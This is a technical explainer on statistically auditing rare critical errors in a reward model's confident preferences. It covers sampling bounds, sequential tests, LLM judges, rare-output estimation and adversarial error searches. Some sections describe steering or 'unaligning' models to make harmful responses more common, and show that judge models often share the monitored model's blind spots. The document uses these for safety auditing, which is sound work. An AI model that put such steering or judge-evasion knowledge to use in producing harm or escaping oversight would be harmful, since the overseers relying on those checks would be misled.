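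In the running example, if λ is 0.1, about 1,000 of the round's 10,000 labels are plain random draws from the pool, so every pair has at least a 0.1% chance of being labeled each round. A label drawn at this minimum chance represents 1,000 pairs, ten times as many as a label in a plain random sample of 10,000. About 900 of the random draws fall in the confident region, where they reveal 0.9 errors on average. Neyman's rule would give the region many more than 900 labels, so the team would need extra audit labels to meet its specification.

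If the team uses the same labels for the audit and for training, it has to calculate the current reward model's error rate before refitting the model on them, because a model's accuracy on its own training data is not a fair test. It also has to record each pair's chance of selection when it draws the pair, since it can't reconstruct the weights later without the old model. A single label with a weight of 1,000 can destabilise training, especially if the label is wrong. The team could use the full weight for the audit and a smaller one for training, but it would then lose the guarantee of finding the best model.

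### What cheap model verdicts add

A language model can judge all 900,000 confident pairs for far less than people would charge. Its verdicts are too unreliable to replace human labels, but they can reduce the variance of an estimate based on them. In prediction-powered inference, the estimated error rate is

(average verdict over all pairs) + (average of human finding minus verdict, over the pairs people labelled),

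where a verdict or finding is 1 if it holds that the reward model is wrong and 0 otherwise. The second average corrects the judge's bias.

When errors are rare, this simple version can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge flags 80% of the wrong pairs in the confident region and 1% of the correct ones. It would flag 720 wrong pairs and 8,991 correct ones. False alarms would be about ten times as common as errors, so by the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the correction term alone would have about ten times the variance of an estimate that ignores the judge.

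Multiplying the verdicts by a well-chosen factor between 0 and 1 fixes this, and the result is then never worse than ignoring the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the verdicts can then be worth at most a multiple of

1/(1 − ρ²)

of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human findings. The table gives this multiple for judges that catch 80% of errors:

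| Pairs without an error that the judge wrongly flags | Boundary errors (35%) | Confident errors (0.1%) | Critical errors (0.005%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.30 |

A judge with a 5% false alarm rate more than doubles the value of human labels in the boundary region but raises it by only 1% in the confident region. To be much use in the confident region, a judge must raise false alarms less often than errors occur there.

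Dorner and colleagues also prove a simpler limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, its verdicts can at most double the value of the human labels. The limit applies under these conditions:

- The estimate is unbiased.
- The human labels are a uniform random sample of the pairs in question.
- The judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right.
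- The estimate uses only the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the human labels, and no other information about the pairs. For judges that give probabilities, they prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference but not for every unbiased method.

The reward model is right on 99.9% of the confident pairs, so a judge has to agree with careful human review on more than 99.9% of them to exceed the limit. Only the judge in the table's last row does. In the boundary region the reward model is right on 65% of pairs, and all four judges are easily more accurate than that. Dorner and colleagues found that the gains on two public benchmarks were usually well below double, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

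On a narrow topic such as drug doses, a specialised judge that can look up the answer could be more accurate than the reward model and so get around the limit. Stratified sampling can also do somewhat better overall, although the limit still applies within any stratum that meets its conditions.

A biased estimate isn't subject to the limit either. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds assumptions about the judge's rates of correct flags and false alarms into the estimate. Those assumptions would have to be extremely accurate for the confident region. If the judge flags 1.08% of the pairs, a false alarm rate of 1% implies an error rate of about 0.1%, while a false alarm rate of 0.9% implies more than 0.2%.

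A judge can't fully replace random human labels unless it is perfect. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) considers a system that compares language models and gradually stops asking people about some of them. If the judge is perfect, the chance of asking a person can shrink to zero and the estimates remain valid, but if it is imperfect and that chance shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate can keep improving at the usual rate, in which four times as much data halves the error. A team with a good but imperfect judge can lower its sampling floor and keep the same precision, but the floor has to stay above zero.

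## Bounding failures too rare to appear in the sample

Under Neyman's rule, the team labels about 3,740 confident pairs, which have only a 17% chance of including any of the 45 critical errors. But even a sample with no critical errors limits how high the critical error rate could be.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of the confident pairs are critical errors and the team labels n pairs at random. Each draw misses the errors with probability 1 − p, so the whole sample is clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out any p that makes this 5% or less. The number of clean labels it needs to rule out a rate of p is therefore

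n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

A random sample needs about 3/p labels to have a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs at rate p, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Conversely, if n labels show no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, describes its use for side effects that no patient in a trial had. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the true rate. The limit depends only on the number of patients, so it can overstate the rate of a very rare side effect. A small trial without adverse events proves little, since the upper limit for 20 patients is still 13.9% by the exact formula in *Statistical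 design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit over repeated samples. It is not the probability that the rate in this particular region is below the limit, which also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

The table gives the labels needed for 95% confidence, including cases where the sample contains an error or two:

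| Rate to rule out | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 0.005% | 59,914 | 94,876 | 125,914 |

If the team finds no critical errors in its 3,740 labels, the upper limit on the critical error rate is 0.08%, or about 720 pairs, which is 16 times the true number. If it uses a full round of 10,000 labels on the confident region and finds no critical errors, the limit is 0.03%, or about 270 pairs.

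These figures apply to simple random samples. If only a fifth of 10,000 clean labels come from simple random draws, the team can safely rely only on those 2,000, which give a limit of about 0.15%.

### When the sample contains an error

With k errors in n labels, the upper limit is the rate p at which a sample would contain k or fewer errors exactly 5% of the time:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

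where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i labels out of n. This is the Clopper–Pearson limit, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean sample. For a large sample of fixed size, the first error raises the limit by 58% and the second raises it by another 33%.

The team's specification calls for an upper limit of 0.01%, or 90 pairs. The table gives 29,956 clean labels, but slightly fewer are enough because the team never draws the same pair twice, so each clean label shrinks the pool that any errors must be in. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives N(1 − 0.05^(1/m)) as a sufficient sample size to rule out m or more errors among N items. With N = 900,000 and m = 91, that is about 29,150 labels, or three rounds.

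The confident region actually contains 45 critical errors, so it meets the specification. But a sample of 29,150 pairs has a 77% chance of including at least one of them, and the region would then fail. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the team would have to label roughly 160,000 pairs and allow up to ten critical errors among them. A region with only five critical errors would pass the 29,150-label test 85% of the time. This kind of audit is practical when the region is much safer than the limit requires.

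### How much a cleverer audit could save

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari study systems in which a filter selects the items people review, and ask how many labels it takes to show that the filter has missed few relevant ones. Active learning is such a filter, and the relevant items it misses are critical errors in the region where the reward model is confident.

Labels from the reviewed boundary pairs provably cannot put an upper limit on the number of errors missed among the confident pairs. Two pools can have identical boundary regions even if the model is right on every confident pair in the first and wrong on every one in the second. The boundary labels would be the same for both pools, so no valid limit based on them can rule out the second. Even if the team labelled all 100,000 boundary pairs, it would have proved nothing about the other 900,000.

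Their second result applies to audits that do sample the unreviewed items. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of passing a region with m or more errors, and β the highest acceptable chance of failing a region with none. Then on a region with no errors, the audit must label on average at least

(1 − β − δ) × N/m

unreviewed items. This holds even if the audit chooses each item in light of all the labels so far. To see why, suppose someone hides m errors at random in a clean region. An audit that would have looked at T items has at most an mT/N chance of looking at one of the errors. If it doesn't, it sees exactly what it would have seen in the clean region and gives the same verdict.

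With δ and β both at 5%, the team needs at least about 8,900 labels, whatever method it uses. The plain random audit needs 29,150, so a cleverer method could reduce the number by at most a factor of about three.

The result applies to audits that must work wherever the errors are. A team can use fewer labels if it assumes it knows where the errors are. For example, about 650 clean labels from the 20,000 confident medical pairs are enough to show that those pairs contain at most 90 critical errors. But those labels provide no evidence about the other 880,000 pairs.

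The formulas and the proofs also assume that labellers never miss an error. If they catch only 80% of critical errors, ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 37,400 clean labels instead of 29,956.

### Stopping early

A team that has to label tens of thousands of pairs will want to check the results along the way. It can safely abandon the audit at any point, because abandoning it can't cause a bad region to pass. But stopping and passing the region as soon as the results look good makes the team more likely to pass a bad one.

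Suppose the true error rate is exactly 1% and the team wants to show that it is lower. The team labels 299 pairs and passes the region if there are no errors. Otherwise it continues to 473 labels and passes the region if there is only one error, or to 628 and passes it if there are only two. Each test alone would pass the region about 5% of the time, but the three together pass it 9.3% of the time. More tests would raise this further. One remedy is to fix the number of tests before starting and divide the 5% among them. With three tests at 1.67% each, the first would need 408 labels without an error instead of 299.

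A more flexible method uses betting. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each random label, bets part of its money that the pair is not a critical error. The odds are fair if the critical error rate is exactly 0.01%. If the team bets a share s of its money, a clean pair multiplies the total by 1 + s × 0.0001/0.9999, and a critical error multiplies it by 1 − s. If the true rate is 0.01% or higher, the money can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every label and pass the region as soon as it has $20.

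The size of the stake determines how the audit responds to errors:

- **Staking everything** reproduces the zero-failure rule. The team reaches $20 after 29,956 clean labels, but a single critical error leaves it with nothing.
- **Staking half** takes about 59,900 clean labels, plus about 13,900 more for each critical error found.
- **Splitting the first dollar** equally between these two strategies takes about 35,300 clean labels, and the team still has money to continue if it finds an error.

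With 45 critical errors in the region, the half-stake strategy would need about 195,000 labels on average if the team drew pairs with replacement. Betting saves the most labels when the region has far fewer critical errors than the limit allows.

The team can run a separate bet against every possible error rate. The rates whose bets have not yet reached $20 form a confidence sequence, a range that contains the true rate at every stage of the audit with at least 95% probability.

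*RiLACS* (2021) applies such sequences to risk-limiting election audits. Officials draw random paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and they count all the ballots by hand if it never gets there. The risk limit is the maximum chance of confirming a wrong result. Setting the stakes from the reported vote totals let the audits stop significantly earlier than existing methods that sample individual ballots. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies the approach to accounting, where some items can be more likely to be sampled than others.

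*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes an election audit that includes each ballot in the sample independently with the same probability. If the reported margins in the 2016 US presidential election were correct, an audit with a 5% risk limit that sampled 1% of ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the result in 42 states. Officials can start sampling before they have a complete list of ballots, and a team could likewise sample preference pairs as they enter its pool.

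Elections are easier to audit because every ballot helps to show whether a candidate has more than half the votes, which is usually the question, while a clean label reveals very little about a failure rate of 0.01%. Election officials can also fall back on a full count, but labelling all 900,000 confident pairs would take 90 rounds. The team needs a fallback that takes less labelling, such as leaving the pairs out of training, and should choose it before the audit starts.

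### A precedent in legal document review

Lawyers in the United States face a similar problem when a court orders them to hand over relevant emails. They search a large collection, review the hits and set aside the rest, known as the null set. To check what they missed, they read a random sample of the null set. This is an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant. A typical sample has 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

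Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (July 2023) describes a test in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro, the court-appointed special master, estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. For the original null set, the exact binomial upper limit is about 1,550 relevant documents.

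Deal Genius ran one more search, proposed by O2COOL, which returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to question the elusion test, but a random sample of that size had an 89% chance of missing all 28, so this was likely even if Deal Genius had done everything correctly. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search, which had returned 18 new documents (50 including related ones).

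The random sample showed roughly how much the first searches had missed, and the targeted search found specific documents. The team's specification calls for both kinds of check.

A search can also miss most of the relevant documents and still have a low elusion rate if they are rare. Suppose the boundary region contained five of the pool's 50 critical errors and active learning found all five. It would have found only 10% of the critical errors, but the elusion rate in the confident region would be 0.005%.

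### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers have estimated much lower failure rates for language models by making failures more common and then using importance weights to correct the estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) did this for small models, estimating how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular token (a word or word fragment) as its next output. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed each method they compared only 65,536 inputs.

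Two of the methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely and weighted the results. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without needing an example of the rare output. The search methods were more accurate, but they fail when examples are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton point out that almost any method of provoking failures can be adapted to estimate how often they occur, provided the weights can be calculated.

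In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt. They tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response to each. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response.

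To avoid generating so many responses, they use a less safe version of the model, called the proposal model:

1. Collect examples of safe and unsafe text and calculate the average difference in the model's internal activations between them. Adding this "steering vector" to the activations makes harmful responses more likely.
2. Keep the proposal close to the original model by mixing the two models' token probabilities, and by returning to the original after the first few tokens.
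3. Choose the strength of these changes on a small share of the prompts, aiming for estimates that vary as little as possible.
4. Generate responses from the proposal and have an automatic judge decide which are harmful.
5. Weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of responses.

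Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 responses and the proposal once in ten. Among 500 responses from the proposal, about 50 are harmful. If each harmful response has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful response.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and estimated rates of harmful responses near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their comparison was imprecise at that rate because their reference sample of 10,000 responses would contain about one harmful response, which is consistent with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

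They also found that rewording a request could greatly change the probability. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low for another.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by changing the model's weights. They guide the training with a substitute score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, so they need no examples of the failure. They also add a penalty to discourage the proposal from concentrating on a few ways of failing. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The models were small, and a program could check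 for the events in that test, such as the presence of a particular token. Even so, for events rarer than one in ten million, 5% of the estimates from one model were off by a factor of about 16 or more.

As with an overconfident sampling score, the estimate can look stable but be too low if the proposal undersamples some of the ways the original model can fail.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure how often artificial prompts cause extreme behaviour, such as a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Their method needs no access to the model's internals. They first gave 1,000 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the longest tenth of the responses exceeded 878 tokens. They varied the prompts that produced those responses to create a new set whose responses all exceeded 878 tokens, took the top tenth again, and repeated the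 process. In the fourth set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, which gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses, and ordinary sampling would have produced about one such case in that many.

The method Eshra and colleagues use needs a score that shows how close a response came to the extreme. Length can serve as that score, but a response that gives a dangerous drug dose may have no obvious near misses. The estimated probabilities also depend on how they generate the prompts. Using a different generator changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

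### What carries over to reward models

Most of these savings depend on verdicts being easy to collect in large numbers. Angell and colleagues' judge assessed 1,000 responses to each of 313 requests, or 313,000 verdicts per model. At 1,000 responses per request, the team's 10,000 human labels would cover ten requests.

An automatic judge could replace people only if it detected the errors the audit is meant to find. Suppose it makes the same mistake as the reward model about children's doses and detects only 10 of the 45 critical errors. More samples would then bring the estimate closer to 10 rather than 45. Yang and colleagues could verify their estimates because a program can check whether a token is present, but no program can check in general whether a preference is wrong.

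Steering also doesn't apply directly to the confident region. A reward model normally gives a fixed pair the same scores every time, so there are no rare outputs to make more common. The team needs to find rare pairs, and making those more common requires some idea of what they look like.

These methods are more useful for testing the policy, whose responses do vary. The team could use a steered policy to produce failures that are rare but plausible:

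1. Steer the current policy with examples of dangerous and safe advice about doses.
2. Generate responses to ordinary medical prompts and record how likely the unsteered policy is to write each one.
3. Pair each response with one from the starting policy and score both with the reward model.
4. Have people check the pairs on which the reward model confidently prefers the steered response.

If the policy recommends a dangerous dose once in 2,000 responses, a sample of 500 ordinary responses has a 22% chance of including one. A steered policy that does so once in ten responses would produce about 50 in a sample of the same size. The reward model can score all 500 with little compute, so people need to check only those it scores highly. The recorded probabilities also let the team set aside responses that the real policy would almost never write.

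The team could also have people judge all 500 steered responses, then weight the dangerous ones to estimate how often the real policy gives dangerous advice. This would help the team set the conversion factor a, which links the critical error rate in the pool to failures in use. It would take far fewer labels than ordinary sampling, as long as the steered policy covers the main ways of giving dangerous advice.

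Finding no failures would be much weaker evidence, since the steering may have missed the real ones. If 100 of the team's 500 responses come from the unsteered policy and none of the 500 fail, only those 100 give a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate, about 3%.

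## Searching the confident region for errors

A random sample of 10,000 confident pairs contains half a critical error on average, which is too few to show what kinds of mistakes the reward model makes. The team can find more by looking where it suspects errors, or by having people and other models try to provoke them. The success rate of such a search depends on how well the searchers choose pairs, so the team can't use it to estimate the error rate of the whole region. If 20 of 100 suspicious pairs contain critical errors, the region could hold 45 such errors or 4,500.

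### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, worked with a classifier meant to keep advertisements off web pages that contain hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages do. If a classifier misses 5% of them, a person has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss, and critical errors in the running example are just as rare. Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. They changed the design several times:

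1. At first, workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Trusted reviewers took minutes or hours to confirm an error, so workers couldn't tell how well they were doing.
2. The system then showed the classifier's verdict immediately and awarded provisional points. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and always disagreeing with the verdict.
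3. Attenberg and colleagues split the task in two. Workers looking for missed hate speech no longer earned anything for harmless pages, and the system could reject any page that the classifier had clearly flagged.
4. Finally, they made the payment rise with the classifier's confidence. An error at 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents and an error at 75% earned less. A page that the classifier got right but was unsure about earned a small bonus.

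In the final design, 27% of submissions for the hate-speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a random check. For the adult-content classifier, more than 25% of submissions did, compared with 16% of pages in the random check. The random checks took equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence, so they included far more low-confidence predictions than a simple random sample would. The classifiers' ordinary error rates were therefore probably well below 9% and 16%.

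The classifier had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found, whereas most errors in the random checks were near the decision boundary. A new model trained on some of the workers' errors classified the rest fairly well but did poorly on the errors from the random checks. This suggests that the workers had found whole kinds of page that the classifier misclassified.

To adapt the game to a reward model, the team could have workers write a prompt and two responses, show them the model's scores, and pay them more when the worse response outscores the better one by a larger margin. The team should pay only for safety failures, or workers will probably submit minor errors and matters of taste, which are easier to find.

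### Searching by group and by rule

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search for errors in a fixed set of items. Their method sorts confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence. It requests one label from each group, then favours groups where labels have exposed errors, with a bonus for groups with few labels so far. In one test, they trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The method often sampled groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely sampled white cats. It found errors more efficiently than random choice did.

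The method works only if errors cluster and the available features can separate them from correct predictions. It also doesn't make the first error easier to find. Suppose software sorts the 900,000 confident pairs into 1,000 groups of 900, and one group contains all 45 critical errors. Labelling ten pairs per group would use a full round and have a 40% chance of exposing a critical error, about the same as a random sample. Once the team has found one, though, it can label the rest of that group and find the other 44 with fewer than 900 more labels. In their tests, Lakkaraju and colleagues labelled 20% of the confident items, which would be 180,000 pairs here.

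They also counted any prediction above 65% confidence as confident. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that about a third of predictions at 65% confidence should be wrong, so finding errors there may only confirm that the model is well calibrated. They search instead for places where errors are more common than the model's confidence implies. Their method values an error at confidence c at log(1/(1 − c)), which is about 1 at 65% and 7 at 99.9%. They also tested an earlier method for finding many different kinds of confident errors, and labelling the least certain items did better on that method's own measure. A team that rewards its searchers for the number of errors they find could likewise end up searching where the model is least certain.

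In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) used software to guide people's search for errors. The software approximates the model's confident predictions with short rules, for example that a film review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker sees a review that fits the rule and, if it really is positive, rewrites it to be negative while still fitting the rule. On three text datasets, this method scored 32% to 68% higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, measured as errors found minus the cost of the work. Vandenhof and Law had removed part of the training data to make sure there were errors to find. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as choosing them adaptively.

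A rule for a reward model might be that a reply scores higher than the alternative if it names a drug, gives one clear dose and recommends seeing a doctor. A pharmacist could change the dose to a dangerous one and check whether the reply still scores higher.

### Rewording pairs

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs that people have labelled, in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, and tests whether the reward model becomes less confident in the better response. Five alterations change the prompt by adding emphasis marks, odd spacing, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link or typos. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, adding length, adding formatting, translating them, or both translating and formatting them.

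Each pair acts as its own control. Let dᵢ be the model's confidence in the better response of pair i before the alteration, minus its confidence afterwards. The effect size is the average of the dᵢ divided by their standard deviation. If the alteration makes no difference, each dᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs of the dᵢ at random B times and counts how many times, c, the result is at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). Zang and colleagues also provide a procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the positive results of the ten tests.

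Researchers tested 26 reward models on ordinary chat. Their results table shows that 22 lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one alteration. Fifteen did so under alterations to both the prompt and the responses, although the paper's text gives the number as 21. Translating the text lowered confidence for 22 models, substituting synonyms for 20, and adding an irrelevant web link for 13. The models were steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

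Zang and colleagues then trained policies with ten of the reward models, once under normal conditions and once with the alterations. GPT-5 compared each pair of policies. The more vulnerable the reward model was, the more often the policy trained with alterations lost, with a rank correlation of −0.881. They chose five models with low vulnerability and five with high, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would across all 26.

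In the confident region, the team doesn't have the human labels this test needs. It can't simply use the model's own preferred responses as labels either, because it selected these pairs for high confidence, and almost any change would tend to lower that confidence. A reversed preference is more informative than a drop in confidence. If the model prefers response A in English but response B after an accurate translation, one of those preferences must be wrong, and a person can find out which. This check would miss a model that prefers the dangerous dose in every wording.

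### Generating responses the model misjudges

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to find its errors. Their method, REFORM, relies on controlled decoding, in which a score influences which token a language model writes next. It looks for two kinds of error:

- **Good responses with low scores.** A policy trained on people's preferences proposes several likely next tokens. REFORM picks the one that gives the lowest reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent, and repeats this until the response is complete.
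- **Bad responses with high scores.** A policy trained on the same preferences in reverse proposes the tokens, and REFORM picks the one that gives the highest reward.

REFORM starts its search from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, where the reward model was right by the widest margins. The search succeeds if a new bad response outscores the original good one, or a new good response scores below the original bad one. Random edits and prompts based on known weaknesses also found overrated bad responses, but not underrated good ones. In a reward model built on Qwen, REFORM found a weakness with other languages that it was not set up to look for. Adding the failures to the training data made reward models 35% to 45% more robust on average in tests with padded, capitalised, repetitive or misspelled text.

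Pathmanathan and Huang used another language model, Gemini, to check that the good responses were still good and the bad ones still bad. In an audit, people should do this check. In the dose example, the reversed policy could write dangerous advice in whatever style the reward model scores highest. Such a response would show that the reward model can make the error, but not that the real policy would ever write it.

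### A second judge

The team can also have a second judge, meaning another model, re-examine all 900,000 confident pairs and flag those where it disagrees with the reward model. Suppose it flags 2% of the pairs and catches 80% of the errors, both critical and ordinary:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18,000 | 882,000 |
| Confident errors | 720 | 180 |
| Critical errors | 36 | 9 |
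| Pairs per critical error | 500 | 98,000 |

If people label 10,000 of the flagged pairs, they find 20 critical errors on average instead of 0.5. The nine unflagged critical errors are now even harder to find. The team would need to label about 250,000 pairs at random, or 25 rounds, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

### Combining the flags with a random sample

To estimate the number of confident errors, the team can use stratified sampling, with the flagged and unflagged pairs as the two strata. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, as long as the judge finishes flagging before the team draws the samples. With 2,500 labels in each stratum, the standard error is about 260 errors, compared with 400 for a plain random sample of 5,000. Using this judge only to adjust a plain random sample would be equivalent to adding just 3% more labels. The judge helps more in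 stratified sampling because its flags determine which pairs people label.

The same split gives a poor upper limit on critical errors. Suppose the team finds five among the flagged labels and none among the unflagged ones. It can add together a 97.5% limit for each stratum, which keeps the total risk that either limit is too low at 5%. The limits are about 84 and 1,300, for a combined limit of nearly 1,400 critical errors. A plain random sample of 5,000 with no critical errors would give a limit of about 540. Although the judge has flagged most of the errors, the team needs random labels from the unflagged stratum to show that few remain there.

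A better way to meet the specification is to have people label all 18,000 flagged pairs and correct the 36 dangerous preferences. To show that at most 90 critical errors remain, the team then needs to label about 28,560 unflagged pairs and find no critical errors. That is only slightly fewer than the 29,150 pairs it would need without a judge, but the chance of finding no critical errors rises from 23% to 74%. The total is about 46,600 labels, or nearly five rounds. The limit of 90 applies to the corrected preferences, and the reward model itself may keep making the 36 errors until the team retrains it.

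The team can include results from any other search in the same way. It puts every pair the search selected from the pool into a separate group and has people label all of them, so each counts once. The random sample then represents only the remaining pairs. Prompts and responses that workers or software invented don't belong in the estimate, because they were never in the pool.

US medical laboratories also combine random and targeted checks. Federal rules require them to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that the first reader called negative. The sample must include randomly chosen smears and smears from patients at above-average risk of cervical cancer. If a patient later has a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also review any of that patient's negative smears from the previous five years that it still has.

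A random 10% of a laboratory's negative smears includes, on average, only a tenth of the missed cases, however skilled the second reader is. For the team, a random 10% of the confident region would be 90,000 labels, with 4.5 critical errors on average. Targeted checks should find more missed cases per smear, but a laboratory that pooled them with its random checks would overstate how often its negative readings are wrong. It needs to record why it selected each smear, and the team should do the same for each pair.

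### How often models share mistakes

The assumption that the judge catches 80% of errors may be too optimistic, because language models tend to make similar mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. Let p₁ be the reward model's error rate, p₂ the judge's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. Dividing their formula by p₁ gives the share of the reward model's errors that the judge misses:

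p₂ + ρ√(p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁)/p₁).

In the running example, p₁ is 0.1% and p₂ is about 1.9%. If the judge's errors were independent of the reward model's, the judge would miss only 2% of the reward model's errors. A correlation of 0.04 raises this to about 20%, as assumed above, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 46%. At 0.22, the judge misses almost all of them, so even a weak correlation can make a judge useless when errors are this rare. Correlations measured on harder test sets don't transfer directly to the confident region, but the share of errors that judges miss on those sets gives a rough idea of the risk.

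Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer was to a second model. On multiple-choice exam questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer was more surprising than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. The first model was more uncertain about the wrong answer only 59% of the time. A score like this lets the team rank pairs and flag as many as it can check.

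Other results are less favourable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT and Claude models also share confident wrong answers, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

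*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on preference pairs. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At those rates, one of them would catch only about 40% of another's errors. Smaller open-weight models' errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with the leading models' errors, but the smaller models were wrong on about a third of pairs, so as second judges they would flag roughly 300,000 confident pairs.

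Language model judges were even worse at catching confident errors in Rao and Callison-Burch's (2026) *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. The study selected 84 of the most confident errors from each of two models, Jev and Decider, which grade text without writing an explanation. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time and Decider's 86.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. However, these were ratings of single texts rather than preferences, and human raters had often disagreed about them, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

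The table applies these catch rates to the running example, with the judge still flagging 18,000 pairs:

| Share of errors the judge catches | Critical errors flagged | Flagged pairs per critical error | Critical errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed above) | 36 | 500 | 9 |
| 40% (Hossain and colleagues) | 18 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 14% (Rao and Callison-Burch, Decider) | 6 | 3,000 | 39 |
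| 4% (Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev) | 2 | 10,000 | 43 |

Labeling random pairs finds one critical error per 20,000 labels on average, and labeling the pairs flagged by even the worst judge here doubles that rate. A judge that flags 2% of pairs is useful for searching if those pairs contain more than 2% of the errors. But a team that treated unflagged pairs as safe could miss almost all of the critical errors.

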